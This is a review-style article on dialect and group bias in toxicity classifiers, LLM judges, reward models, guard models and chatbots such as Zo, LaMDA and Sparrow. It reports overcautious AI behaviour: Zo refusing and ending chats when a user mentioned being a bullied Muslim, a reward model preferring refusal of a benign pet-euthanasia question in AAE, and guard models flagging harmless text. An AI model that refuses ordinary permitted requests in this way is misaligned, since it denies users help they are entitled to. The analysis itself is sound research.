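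The review also mentions that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. A researcher who submitted a 1,000-token continuation in one piece would have received a score for roughly its first tenth.

Jigsaw says in its closure notice for Perspective, which ends on 31 December 2026, that demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it offers no help with moving to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so researchers will still be able to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts. They cannot use the archive to score a new model's output, so to compare a new detoxification method with an old one, they will need the texts the old method produced and must score both sets of texts with the same classifier.

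The obvious replacements for Perspective share some of its faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, can be biased against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but it can change while its name stays the same, as Perspective did.

### Debiased training and better labels

Adding harmless examples that contain the misleading words to the training data can reduce false positives. Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, tried a version of this for a classifier that detects social bias rather than toxicity, in comments such as "All Asian people are bad drivers". They labelled 5,409 online comments and added counter-narratives to the training data to make the classifier rely less on particular words. Its F1 score, which combines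 the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, rose from 0.64 to 0.86.

The size of this gain is uncertain, because four fifths of the comments were biased, and the F1 score and accuracy given for the original classifier cannot both be right for a test set with that composition. Sahoo and colleagues also chose only comments that already scored high for attacking an identity, so a classifier trained on them had little chance to learn from polite stereotypes, which a toxicity filter is most likely to miss.

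A developer can also reduce false positives for one dialect by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses more toxic texts. Suppose a higher threshold for group B in the first example cuts its false positive rate from 10 to 3 per cent and its detection rate from 90 to 60 per cent. The two groups' measured toxicity rates become almost equal, at 4.7 and 4.1 per cent, but the classifier misses four in ten toxic texts about B and only one in ten about A.

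Some of the errors come from the labels used to train the classifiers. Sap and colleagues told annotators the dialect of the text, and their results suggest that some labeling mistakes are easy to avoid. Other disagreements are harder to settle because the meaning of a text depends on the speaker. Sahoo and colleagues give the example of a comment with a racial slur that they would not consider biased from an African American writer, but would consider biased and highly offensive from anyone else. A classifier given only the text cannot distinguish these cases, however good its labels are.

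Annotators also need a clear definition of toxicity. Jigsaw told the public that a toxic comment is rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but its annotation scheme accepted either condition alone. The link between rudeness and leaving is doubtful, because in an experiment that the 2026 review describes, people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. The review recommends that a new classifier's score show how much people agree about a text, and that its developers publish who the annotators were.

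### Several classifiers at once

Suppose three classifiers each have a false positive rate of 3 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B, and their errors are independent. If a text is flagged by majority vote, the false positive rate falls to 0.3 per cent for A and 2.8 per cent for B. The gap between the groups shrinks from 7 to about 2.5 percentage points, but the ratio rises from about 3 to about 11. If all three classifiers make errors on the same texts, voting leaves the false positive rates unchanged.

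Classifiers trained on the same data, as toxic-bert and Detoxify were, are likely to make the same mistakes. Using tools from different developers offers more protection. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2025) combined three Chinese sentiment classifiers, one of them a general language model. Their majority vote matched human labels for 83.5 per cent of 200 sentences. This is a useful check on the labels overall, but the paper uses it only to assess reliability, and an average over 200 sentences could hide a large difference between groups.

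### Language models as judges

Unlike a fixed toxicity classifier, a general language model can apply a written definition of bias to a text. It is also cheap to use. The whole experiment in *TriEval* (2026), with Claude Haiku as the judge, cost under two dollars.

The judge in *TriEval* detected no bias in any model on any of five demographic dimensions. But Llama 3 and Mistral described male chief executives as confident and decisive, and female ones as empathetic and collaborative. Both descriptions were positive and professional, so they received similar scores. The difference between them is a distributional harm, which a judge can miss if it scores each answer separately.

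*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found substantial disagreement between judges, even though individual judges were reasonably consistent with themselves. The language and style of a response strongly affected how much they disagreed. Raw agreement can hide this disagreement when most texts are safe. If two judges each label a random 98 per cent of texts safe without reading them, they will agree on about 96 per cent of the texts. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero in this case.

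Misspelled text can push a weak judge model towards finding bias. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 3,822 answers to questions about two named people, such as "Who lacked the stamina?", in contexts that did not settle the matter. Four models judged whether each answer favoured one person, the other or neither. The researchers then misspelled about a quarter of the words and asked again.

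| Judge | Neutral verdicts that became biased | Biased verdicts that became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

The misspellings changed about 11 per cent of Llama's neutral verdicts but fewer than 2 per cent of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions could easily be due to chance. The two stronger judges are also the newest models tested, so much of the problem comes from using a small or old model as a judge.

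Here "biased" means only that the judge thought an answer favoured one of the two people. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the choice matched a stereotype, and some mistakes may have come from misspelled names. They also added particles from Singaporean, Indian and West African English, such as "lah" and "yaar", to informal spellings. These changed verdicts about as often as social media fillers such as "lol" did. The test did not include the grammar of any real dialect, so it raises a concern about errors on AAE but does not measure them.

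### Correcting a classifier with human labels

The 2026 review advises researchers to use human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions that they have calibrated against people. Anyone who uses a language model as a judge should publish its settings and instructions. Human labels need not cover every text. A researcher can run a classifier on all of a model's output about a group and then have people label a random sample of the flagged texts and another of the unflagged ones. If p is the toxic share of the first sample and r that of the second, the estimated true rate is

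t = mp + (1 − m)r.

For group B in the first example, the classifier flags 11.6 per cent of the texts. About 15.5 per cent of the flagged texts and 0.2 per cent of the others are toxic, which gives the correct total of 2 per cent. With 500 labels in each sample, the estimate would usually be within about half a percentage point of the true rate. This takes far fewer labels than measuring the false positive rate separately, and the labels come from the texts under study. The method works for any classifier or judge, including one that has since been shut down, if its scores were saved. But the annotators must understand the dialect, because the method treats their labels as correct.

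## Audits of reward models and guard models

Current systems usually rank candidate answers with a reward model and block text with a guard model, and rely less on the older toxicity classifiers. The newer models use more context, but they also learn from human judgements, so they could pick up the same prejudices about dialects and groups.

Many reward models learn from pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry rule. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, an annotator should prefer a with probability

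1/(1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices. If annotators see the same answer in standard English and in AAE, and choose the standard version 60 per cent of the time, training gives that version a score about 0.41 higher. A re-ranker choosing between the two then always returns the standard version, although the annotators chose the AAE version 40 per cent of the time.

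### Reward models and African American English

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models for this bias. They used RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt, and removed the programming tasks. This left 1,843 prompts in what they call White Mainstream English. Software then converted each prompt and both answers into AAE. Ten rules changed the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and ten more changed the spelling to reflect pronunciation. In earlier checks, AAE speakers judged each grammar rule correct at least 91.4 per cent of the time. They gave the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

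A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. All 17 models were less accurate in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One of the most accurate models fell from 89 to 85 per cent, which raised its error rate by more than a third.

Some of the new errors concerned safety. When a user asked in standard English for their partner's phone PIN, one model preferred the answer that refused, but in AAE it preferred the answer that gave the PIN. Another model became too cautious. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, it preferred a supportive answer in standard English but a refusal when the answers were in AAE.

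Mire and colleagues also compared each answer's score in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the standard versions higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. If these are standard deviations of the within-pair differences, and those differences are roughly normal, the AAE version scored lower in about 67 to 85 per cent of pairs.

The result was much less clear for text written by people. The researchers used 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, paired with human-written standard English versions. Six models scored the standard versions higher, nine scored the AAE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. Most of the differences were small. Mire and colleagues point out that these texts had no prompts and looked unlike the answers that reward models usually score. But the machine-made AAE may also have scored badly because it sounded unnatural. The study had no control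 with equally unnatural standard English text, which could have separated the effect of dialect from the effect of odd wording.

When the user wrote in AAE, all 17 models still scored the standard English answer above the AAE one, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. The range after a standard English prompt was 0.39 to 0.96, so the user's dialect made little difference. Ranking with these models would steer conversations towards standard English, which some users may prefer. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than a standard English one.

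### From scores to selected answers

A moderate difference in scores can noticeably reduce a dialect's share under best-of-*n*. Suppose a model writes a tenth of its candidates in AAE. Reward scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each dialect, but the AAE average is half a standard deviation lower. Best-of-4 would return an AAE answer 5.9 per cent of the time, and best-of-16 4.1 per cent. The share would fall much further if every AAE answer ranked below every standard one.

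This is a prediction, since Mire and colleagues scored fixed texts and did not run best-of-*n*. The effect on a real chatbot could be smaller, because most current models seldom answer in AAE unless a user asks for it, so a re-ranker would have few AAE candidates to discard.

A reward model could still choose worse answers for people who write in African American English (AAE). The 4-point fall in accuracy doesn't measure this directly, because the software translated the answers as well as the prompts. A chatbot would more often choose between standard English answers to an AAE question. The reward models tested were also fairly small (1.8 to 20 billion parameters), and the largest current ones may behave differently.

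### Cultural preferences

Reward models can also respond to surface signs of a culture. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a test with 8,576 prompts in ten languages, each language standing for one culture. The prompts covered customs, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, the reward model had to pick the only suitable answer out of four, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

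The best model, a large general language model acting as a judge, averaged 76.5 per cent. It scored 83.4 per cent in German, 69.9 per cent in Arabic and 71.5 per cent in English, its second-lowest result. By contrast, a specialised reward model with 70 billion parameters did best in English (77.5 per cent) and worst in Vietnamese (64.3 per cent). The questions varied by language, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the questions were. The leading models did consistently well on safety and worst on values.

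In a further experiment on Arabic, Chinese and Spanish cultures, Zhang and colleagues changed either the cultural facts in an answer or only its surface, by removing the name of the culture, switching the language or rephrasing. The best reward models' scores changed most when the facts changed, but the weaker models' scores changed more with the surface. A re-ranker that uses a weak reward model might therefore choose an answer because it names the right country, even if the custom it describes is wrong. When the researchers scored the same answers in several languages, two of the reward models favoured English.

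These weaknesses carried over to re-ranked output. When 20 reward models each chose the best of 16 candidate answers on three other cultural tests, the models that had done better on the original test usually chose better answers.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a judge model with 7 billion parameters to write out cultural criteria before giving its verdict. Its accuracy in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese rose from 62.6 to 78.8 per cent. Much of the gain probably came from the training data, because a rival method rose from 54.6 to 75.5 per cent when they retrained it in a comparable way.

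All of these tests measure whether a reward model can identify the right answer for a given culture, not which culture it favours when the user doesn't name one. If users ask for wedding meal ideas, a re-ranker could choose European menus every time without making a factual error.

### More candidates, more errors

Any flaw in a reward model matters more as the number of candidates, *n*, grows. Suppose one answer in 100 exploits a flaw and scores higher than every answer that does not. The chance of selecting an answer that exploits the flaw is 3.9 per cent with four candidates, 15 per cent with 16, and more than 99 per cent with 512.

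The decline that Yu and colleagues found on school mathematics also occurred on two harder sets of problems. The second network behind their penalty for unfamiliar answers learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features for typical answers. If T(x) is the reward model's features for an answer x and P(x) is the second network's prediction of them, the new score is

r(x) − λ‖P(x) − T(x)‖²,

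where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction is usually poor for unusual answers, so they lose the most. The researchers trained the second network only on school mathematics.

| Test | Reward model, best *n* | Reward model, *n* = 512 | With penalty, *n* = 512 | Penalty alone, *n* = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
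| Difficult reasoning tasks | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the reasoning tasks, accuracy fell almost to zero with 512 candidates. On both harder tests, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer and did not use the reward model's score. Using the score to choose among so many candidates therefore made the results worse. A reward model trained for those tasks might have done better.

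These declines are easy to detect because the problems have correct answers. But no measure of accuracy will show whether a re-ranker discards more text in a minority dialect as *n* grows.

### Re-ranking for individual users

A single reward model applies one standard to everyone, although people disagree about what is toxic. Slanina (2026), in *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, a bachelor's thesis, tested best-of-8 with a separate profile for each user. The data came from PRISM, in which participants rated model answers from 0 to 100. For each type of toxicity c, such as insults or threats, a user's profile value is

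w = Σ d(x)T(x) / Σ d(x),

where T(x) is the Perspective score of answer x for that type, and d(x) is one minus the user's rating divided by 100. The value is high if the user disliked the toxic answers. If someone gives a rating of 10 to an answer with a score of 0.6, and 80 to one with a score of 0.1, the value is 0.51. With the two ratings reversed, it would be 0.19. The value also rises when a user simply sees more toxic text, and Slanina found that this exposure accounted for most of it.

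Two of the four scorers were language models that read the user's profile and the candidates. The other two compared scores from Detoxify with a target based on the profile. Slanina measured success by comparing the Perspective scores of the selected answer with those of the answer the user had preferred in PRISM. The average difference was 23 to 28 per cent smaller than for a single ordinary answer. The absolute reduction was small, from 0.0198 to between 0.0142 and 0.0152 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most answers were hardly toxic.

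Little of the improvement came from personalisation. The simplest scorer did better with the average user's profile (0.0135) than with each person's own (0.0143). For the two Detoxify scorers, using someone else's profile made no detectable difference to the average error. Personalisation did help the simplest scorer on the types of toxicity to which a user was most sensitive. On those types, the selected answer was more toxic than the user's preferred one 41.2 per cent of the time with the user's own profile and 44.5 per cent with a random one.

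All four scorers also chose milder answers than the ones people preferred. One participant asked how supporters of an abortion ban justify its effects on poor women and women of colour. The participant preferred an answer that gave the supporters' reasons and had a toxicity score of 0.24. The simplest scorer chose a vaguer answer with a score of 0.02.

The error fell on average for every ethnic group, and with one language model judge it fell about twice as much for Black participants as for white participants. However, there were only 50 results for Black participants, compared with 538 for white participants. The profiles and the measure of success both depend on Perspective, so errors in its scores could affect the comparison between groups.

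### Guard models and mentions of groups

Dedicated guard models seem to raise fewer false alarms than general language models in the same role. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general models on about 200 texts, half of them harmful, from each of six safety benchmarks. The general models wrongly flagged 32.9 per cent of the harmless texts on average, and every guard model had a lower rate. One general model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 85 per cent of the harmless texts in a slightly larger set, including a sentence about coming out to one's parents.

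Among the guard models, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5 per cent of the harmful text, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2 per cent, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Hu did not break down the errors by group or dialect.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares how often three guard models flagged sentences about different groups. The sentences were in English, came from the web, and had already been flagged by at least one of four training-data filters. The table shows the results, and its last column shows how many of the sentences contained a term from C4's block list of sexual words.

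| Group mentioned | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard | Sexual word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% | 48.5% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% | 76.8% |
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% | 47.3% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% | 61.4% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the guard models flag sentences about marginalised groups too often. But the table gives flag rates, not false positive rates, and the sentences differ in more than the group they mention. The last column rises and falls with the others, so the guard models may have been flagging sexual content. Almost all the sentences about Central Americans contained a listed word, and many could have come from pornographic pages. The list also catches harmless text, such as sex education, so the table does not show how much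 of the difference between groups is justified.

Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3 per cent of those that the guard models flagged. This figure is not an error rate for the guard models, because the students were deciding whether to remove a text from a collection, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed. For example, all three guard models flagged an advertisement for call girls, but the students recommended keeping it because removal would make sex workers less visible. A developer might reasonably not want a chatbot to write one.

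### The same sentence about different groups

Changing only the group named in a sentence removes these differences in content. Wang and Song (2026) did this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with 421 HateCheck templates and seven groups. They tested four general language models instructed to detect hate speech, so their results may not apply to dedicated guard models.

Differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. Some groups seemed to have more false positives in the full HateCheck set, but this was mainly because the set includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. The difference still matters to people who use such words about themselves. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services also flagged reclaimed slurs and replies arguing against hate speech too often.

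Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Both models were about 96 per cent accurate overall, with hateful and harmless sentences weighted equally, so the usual summary figure would not have revealed the problem.

The models' explanations suggest a reason for the missed hate against women. Hy4 Preview treated a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about another group as hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates in which it missed hate against women. Including a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not eliminate the difference. A filter with this weakness would leave more hostile text about women in the output, even if it rejected harmless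 text about all groups equally often.

Combining the four models would help less than one might expect, because all four failed together on a sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

### Dialect or unfamiliar text

An August 2026 audit of filters for image generators includes the control that the reward model study lacked. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic image prompts from standard American English into each of five other English dialects. They also added random typing errors to the standard prompts until CLIP, a model that represents text as numbers, placed each misspelled prompt as far from the original as the dialect version. If a filter reacts only to unfamiliar text, the typing errors should have about the same effect as the dialect.

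The table covers two of the filters tested. NSFW-T is a small open classifier from 2022, and LatentGuard compares prompts with a list of harmful concepts. In standard English, their false positive rates were 15.6 and 3.8 per cent. The other figures are changes from those rates, in percentage points.

| Dialect | NSFW-T, dialect | NSFW-T, typing errors | LatentGuard, dialect | LatentGuard, typing errors |
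|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Chicano English | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| Indian English | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Jamaican English | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 |

AAE doubled NSFW-T's false positive rate, while typing errors, the control, hardly changed it, which rules out general unfamiliarity as the cause. The bias does not affect all dialects, since Indian English made no difference and Jamaican English lowered the rate.

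The same explanation does not work for LatentGuard's false positives. Typing errors raised them about as much as the dialects did, and more than three of the five dialects did. Dialect did affect LatentGuard's results on toxic prompts. It flagged 15.1 percentage points more of them when they were in AAE, while typing errors lowered the rate by 3.6 points.

The third filter, OpenAI's moderation service, flagged only about five of the 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English, and this number did not change noticeably in any dialect. However, it caught fewer toxic prompts in dialect. It detected 30.0 per cent of them in standard English, 26.9 per cent in AAE and 25.4 per cent in Jamaican English. Typing errors accounted for more than a third of the fall in AAE and more than half in Jamaican English. The detection rate also fell from 31.9 per cent in standard German to 24.1 per cent in Bavarian,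 and from 27.7 per cent in standard Arabic to 25.2 per cent in Egyptian Arabic. Haq and Saldías found a related pattern in chatbots, whose answers were more negative when the instruction was in dialect, particularly on politics and religion.

The typing errors do not control for everything that changed in the rewritten prompts, because GPT-5.4 sometimes added slang as well as dialect grammar. For example, "exhausted" became "tired as hell", and a skateboarder's jump became "a sick jump trick". NSFW-T may have been reacting to "hell" or "sick". No native speakers checked whether the rewritten prompts sounded natural. The study used short descriptions of images, so the exact rates may not apply to a filter that checks a chatbot's answers.

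Kim and colleagues then tested whether more varied training data would help. They retrained a classifier of the same design as NSFW-T on standard English only, and its false positive rates in the dialects differed from its standard English rate by 11.5 points on average. The average difference fell to 0.1 points when 1 per cent of the training examples were in dialect, and disappeared when the training data had equal amounts of all six varieties. The test prompts came from the same machine-made collection as the training prompts, so the classifier may have learned GPT-5.4's version of each dialect. Kim and colleagues did not test it on prompts written by speakers of the dialects.

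## What built and deployed systems show

Three research papers from 2022 describe how the chatbots LaMDA, Sparrow and BlenderBot 3 checked their own replies, and journalists tested an earlier chatbot, Microsoft's Zo, from the outside. All four systems are now outdated. For current ones, the main records are system cards, in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

### Topic blocking in Zo

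Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, nine months after it shut down Tay, a chatbot that internet users had taught to repeat racist abuse. To avoid a repeat, Microsoft kept Zo away from whole subjects. At launch, Zo refused to discuss politics, Brexit or Black Lives Matter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) describes more than a year of conversations with the chatbot Zo. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened, but refused to talk about religion or politics after "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim". It replied casually to a remark about going to church on Sunday but brushed off a mention of a bar mitzvah. Flagged words triggered such refusals whatever else the message said, and Zo ended the conversation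 if the user persisted.

The two messages about bullying differ only in the mention of being Muslim, which is good evidence that this mention triggered the refusal. The evidence that Zo treated Christianity better is weaker, because one journalist chose the examples and they compare a church visit with a bar mitzvah, not the same sentence about each religion. Microsoft declined to explain the bar mitzvah reply. Zo's reactions to words such as "Jews" and "Arabs" became somewhat milder after Quartz asked about the problem.

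The blocking did not reliably keep out hostile statements either. *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*, an article in Entrepreneur, reports that BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", despite the ban on discussing religion. Microsoft said it had corrected the error. The blocking could therefore deny a Muslim user a sympathetic reply and still let through an insult to Islam.

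### LaMDA: a threshold, then a ranking

In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described a family of Google dialogue models in which the same model wrote several candidate replies and scored each one. After writing a reply, the model processed a few extra tokens naming a quality, such as "unsafe", and the score was the probability it gave to the desired rating. Scoring took little extra computation because the model had already processed the conversation and the reply.

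The system first discarded every candidate whose predicted safety was below a threshold. It then ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and returned the best. Suppose a vague reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.05, and a more detailed one has 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The vague reply scores 3.1 and the detailed one 3.5, so the system returns the detailed one, although it is less certain to make sense. Without the last two terms, the ranking would favour bland replies. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" already scores 70 per cent on sensibleness.

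The formula therefore encourages variety across prompts, since a specific reply has to fit its own conversation, but not among replies to the same prompt. If a user asks the same question many times, the system keeps choosing whichever kind of reply scores highest.

Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model, some of them deliberately provocative, to provide training data for the safety score. Other crowdworkers judged each reply against a list of safety objectives. The researchers tested the models on 1,458 turns from provocative conversations. The table shows the share of replies that crowdworkers rated safe, along with quality ratings from a separate set of conversations.

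| Version | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, 2 billion parameters | 84.8% | 76.6% | 46.5% | 10.8% |
| Pre-trained, 137 billion | 88.0% | 80.2% | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| With safety and quality training, 137 billion | 94.6% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 23.2% |
| Full LaMDA, 137 billion | 95.2% | 92.3% | 79.0% | 25.7% |
| Full LaMDA, 2 billion | 93.8% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 23.4% |

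Safety and quality training, which included the filter and the ranking, cut the largest LaMDA model's unsafe replies from 12.0 to 5.4 per cent. The rate fell further to 4.8 per cent in full LaMDA, which could also look up facts, but that drop could be due to chance. Even the smallest LaMDA was safer than the largest model without this training.

Thoppilan and colleagues also used the scores to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the original training data, then trained the model further on them. The comparison introduced the filter, the new ranking and the extra training together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. Because the scores were used both to filter replies and to select training data, a biased safety score could do damage twice, by rejecting harmless replies and by removing similar text from the training data.

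Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their safety objectives can miss a distributional harm. They write that each reply might pass while the model still rarely refers to women as CEOs in conversations about management. They present this as a possibility rather than a measured result, but they point to one small example from a demonstration in which LaMDA played Mount Everest. It wrote that it had been happy to see Hillary become the first person on the summit, and left out Tenzing Norgay.

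The researchers also combined all their safety objectives into a single score, which they note makes it hard to tell the objectives apart. The fall in unsafe replies could have come mostly from fewer insults or less dangerous advice, with little change in stereotypes.

### Sparrow: preferences and rules in one score

DeepMind's Sparrow had 23 separate rules, so its developers could see which kinds of harm their methods reduced. One reward model predicted which answer people would prefer, and another predicted whether an answer broke each rule. Separate rules also made the second model more accurate. It predicted whether an answer broke any rule with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a classifier with a single notion of harm.

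For each reply, the full system generated eight candidates. Four came straight from the model and four drew on web search results. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* gives the score of each candidate as

[eʳ / (eʳ + eᵐ)] × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n),

where r is the candidate's preference score, m is the average preference score on a set of test answers, and Rᵢ is the estimated probability that the candidate follows rule i. Here n is the number of rules. The first factor is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the candidate to an average answer. The second is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

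Unlike LaMDA's threshold, this formula can choose an answer that almost certainly breaks a rule if its preference score is high enough. This is because each rule counts for less as the geometric mean covers more of them. With 20 rules, an average answer that follows each with probability 0.99 scores 0.5 × 0.99, or about 0.50. Another answer has a preference score one point above average, which makes its first factor 0.73, but it has only a 5 per cent chance of following the rule against stereotypes. If it follows the other 19 rules with probability 0.99, its second factor is 0.85 and its total is 0.62, so the system would choose it over the average answer.

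Re-ranking still increased how often people preferred Sparrow's answers, for all three kinds of model the researchers tried. The table shows a narrower measure, how often raters found an answer with web evidence both plausible and supported by that evidence.

| Model | Without full re-ranking | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 70% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on good answers | 57% | 76% |
| Trained with reinforcement learning | 68% (best of 2) | 78% |

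Each figure is based on 174 to 364 answers. The gains of 19 and 10 percentage points are too large to be chance, but the one-point difference for the prompted model could be. The re-ranker also decided whether to answer with or without a web search, and better decisions about that may explain part of the benefit.

The final system, which combined reinforcement learning and re-ranking, broke a rule in 8 per cent of conversations in which people deliberately tried to make it do so. The improvement did not extend to the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions and insults, or to the rules on medical and legal advice. The researchers suggest that this was because they had less training data for these rules, web pages sometimes supported a stereotyped answer, and many people who rated preferences had never worked on the rules. The stereotype rule had 546 ratings, compared with 4,302 for the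 rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

The choice of raters could also have affected which statements counted as stereotypes. All of them lived in Britain, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, and 81 per cent were white.

### Sparrow's stereotype tests

Sparrow's developers also tested for stereotypes with three existing sets of questions. Winogender and Winobias use sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car" to test whether the model links "she" to the mechanic. BBQ asks about people from different groups. For some of its questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "I don't know". For example, a text might mention an old and a young employee, and the question might be which one is bad with computers.

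The basic bias score is

s = 2M₁/(M₁ + M₂) − 1,

where M₁ is the number of answers that fit a stereotype and M₂ the number that go against one. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means an even balance. For ambiguous BBQ questions, the researchers multiplied s by the share of wrong answers, so a model that correctly says "I don't know" gets a score near zero.

| Test | Prompted model | After reinforcement learning |
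|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Winobias, harder sentences | about 0.36 | about 0.36 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |

On the harder WinoBias sentences, both models' accuracy was about 36 percentage points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype. On ambiguous BBQ questions, bias rose in 10 of the 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance.

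Most of the BBQ increase came from the model answering questions it should have left open. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87 to 65 per cent. The average scores imply that, out of 100 such questions, the model gave about 9 wrong answers that fitted a stereotype and 4 that went against one before reinforcement learning, and about 22 and 13 afterwards. It gave many more wrong answers, but the share that were stereotyped hardly rose and may have fallen slightly. The extra wrong answers still harm the users who receive them.

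The paper attributes the rise in bias to reinforcement learning, and its results do not show that re-ranking caused any of it. For Winogender and Winobias, the researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two fixed answers, so there were no candidates to rank. For BBQ, they sampled answers and compared the prompted model with the one trained by reinforcement learning. Sparrow's reinforcement learning started from a model already trained on examples of good answers, so that earlier training may also have contributed.

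Re-ranking could push in the same direction, because it used the same kinds of reward model as the training. If people prefer a confident answer to "I don't know", the ranking would favour it too. Re-ranking could also push the other way if the stereotype rule caught enough of these answers. Testing the same model with one candidate and with eight would show which happens.

The BBQ results may not closely match ordinary conversations. Without examples, the prompted model declined every BBQ question, so the researchers first showed it five questions with correct answers. The models still gave stereotyped answers with these examples, which real users do not normally provide.

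Another test measured whether Sparrow answered factual questions about some groups more accurately than others. Web evidence raised accuracy for most groups, but its effect on the differences between groups varied. Accuracy was linked to gender on one set of questions only when Sparrow used evidence, while evidence removed a link between accuracy and country on another set. The test covered the people the questions were about, so it does not show how well Sparrow served users from those groups.

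### BlenderBot 3: filters on a public website

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Meta chatbot with up to 175 billion parameters that adults in the United States could use on a public website. A separate safety classifier and a keyword list checked both the user's message and the bot's reply. If either flagged a problem, the bot changed the subject with an unrelated remark. It had fixed messages for a few topics, such as self-harm and Covid-19.

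Replacing a rejected reply affects the output differently from drawing another one. In the notation used earlier for threshold filters, the user receives x with probability

q(x) = p(x)c(x) + (1 − Z)r(x),

where Z is again the share of replies that the filter accepts and r(x) is the probability that x is the replacement. The accepted replies keep their original probabilities, and all the rejected probability goes to the replacements. If the replacements never coincide with accepted replies, entropy changes by (1 − Z) times the difference between the entropy of the replacements and that of the rejected replies. A filter that replaces 5 per cent of replies with one fixed message therefore loses all the variety within that 5 per cent.

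Such a filter can also wrongly flag a harmless reply, and the user then gets a pointless change of subject. Suppose it flags 20 per cent of harmless replies to users of one dialect and 5 per cent of those to other users. Both groups still get a reply every time, but users of the first dialect get a pointless change of subject four times as often. Counting completed conversations would not reveal this difference.

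Shuster and colleagues tested the models for bias with HolisticBias, which inserts terms for different groups into the same sentences. The model's perplexity differed significantly for 77 per cent of pairs of terms within a category, such as two nationalities, in the 3-billion-parameter model and for 74 per cent in the largest one.

The researchers tested the raw models before adding the safety tools, so these numbers do not show how biased the public chatbot was. Word differences unrelated to prejudice also affect the score. The largest model scored 81 per cent for invented words with no meaning, compared with 71 per cent for race and ethnicity and 76 per cent for religion.

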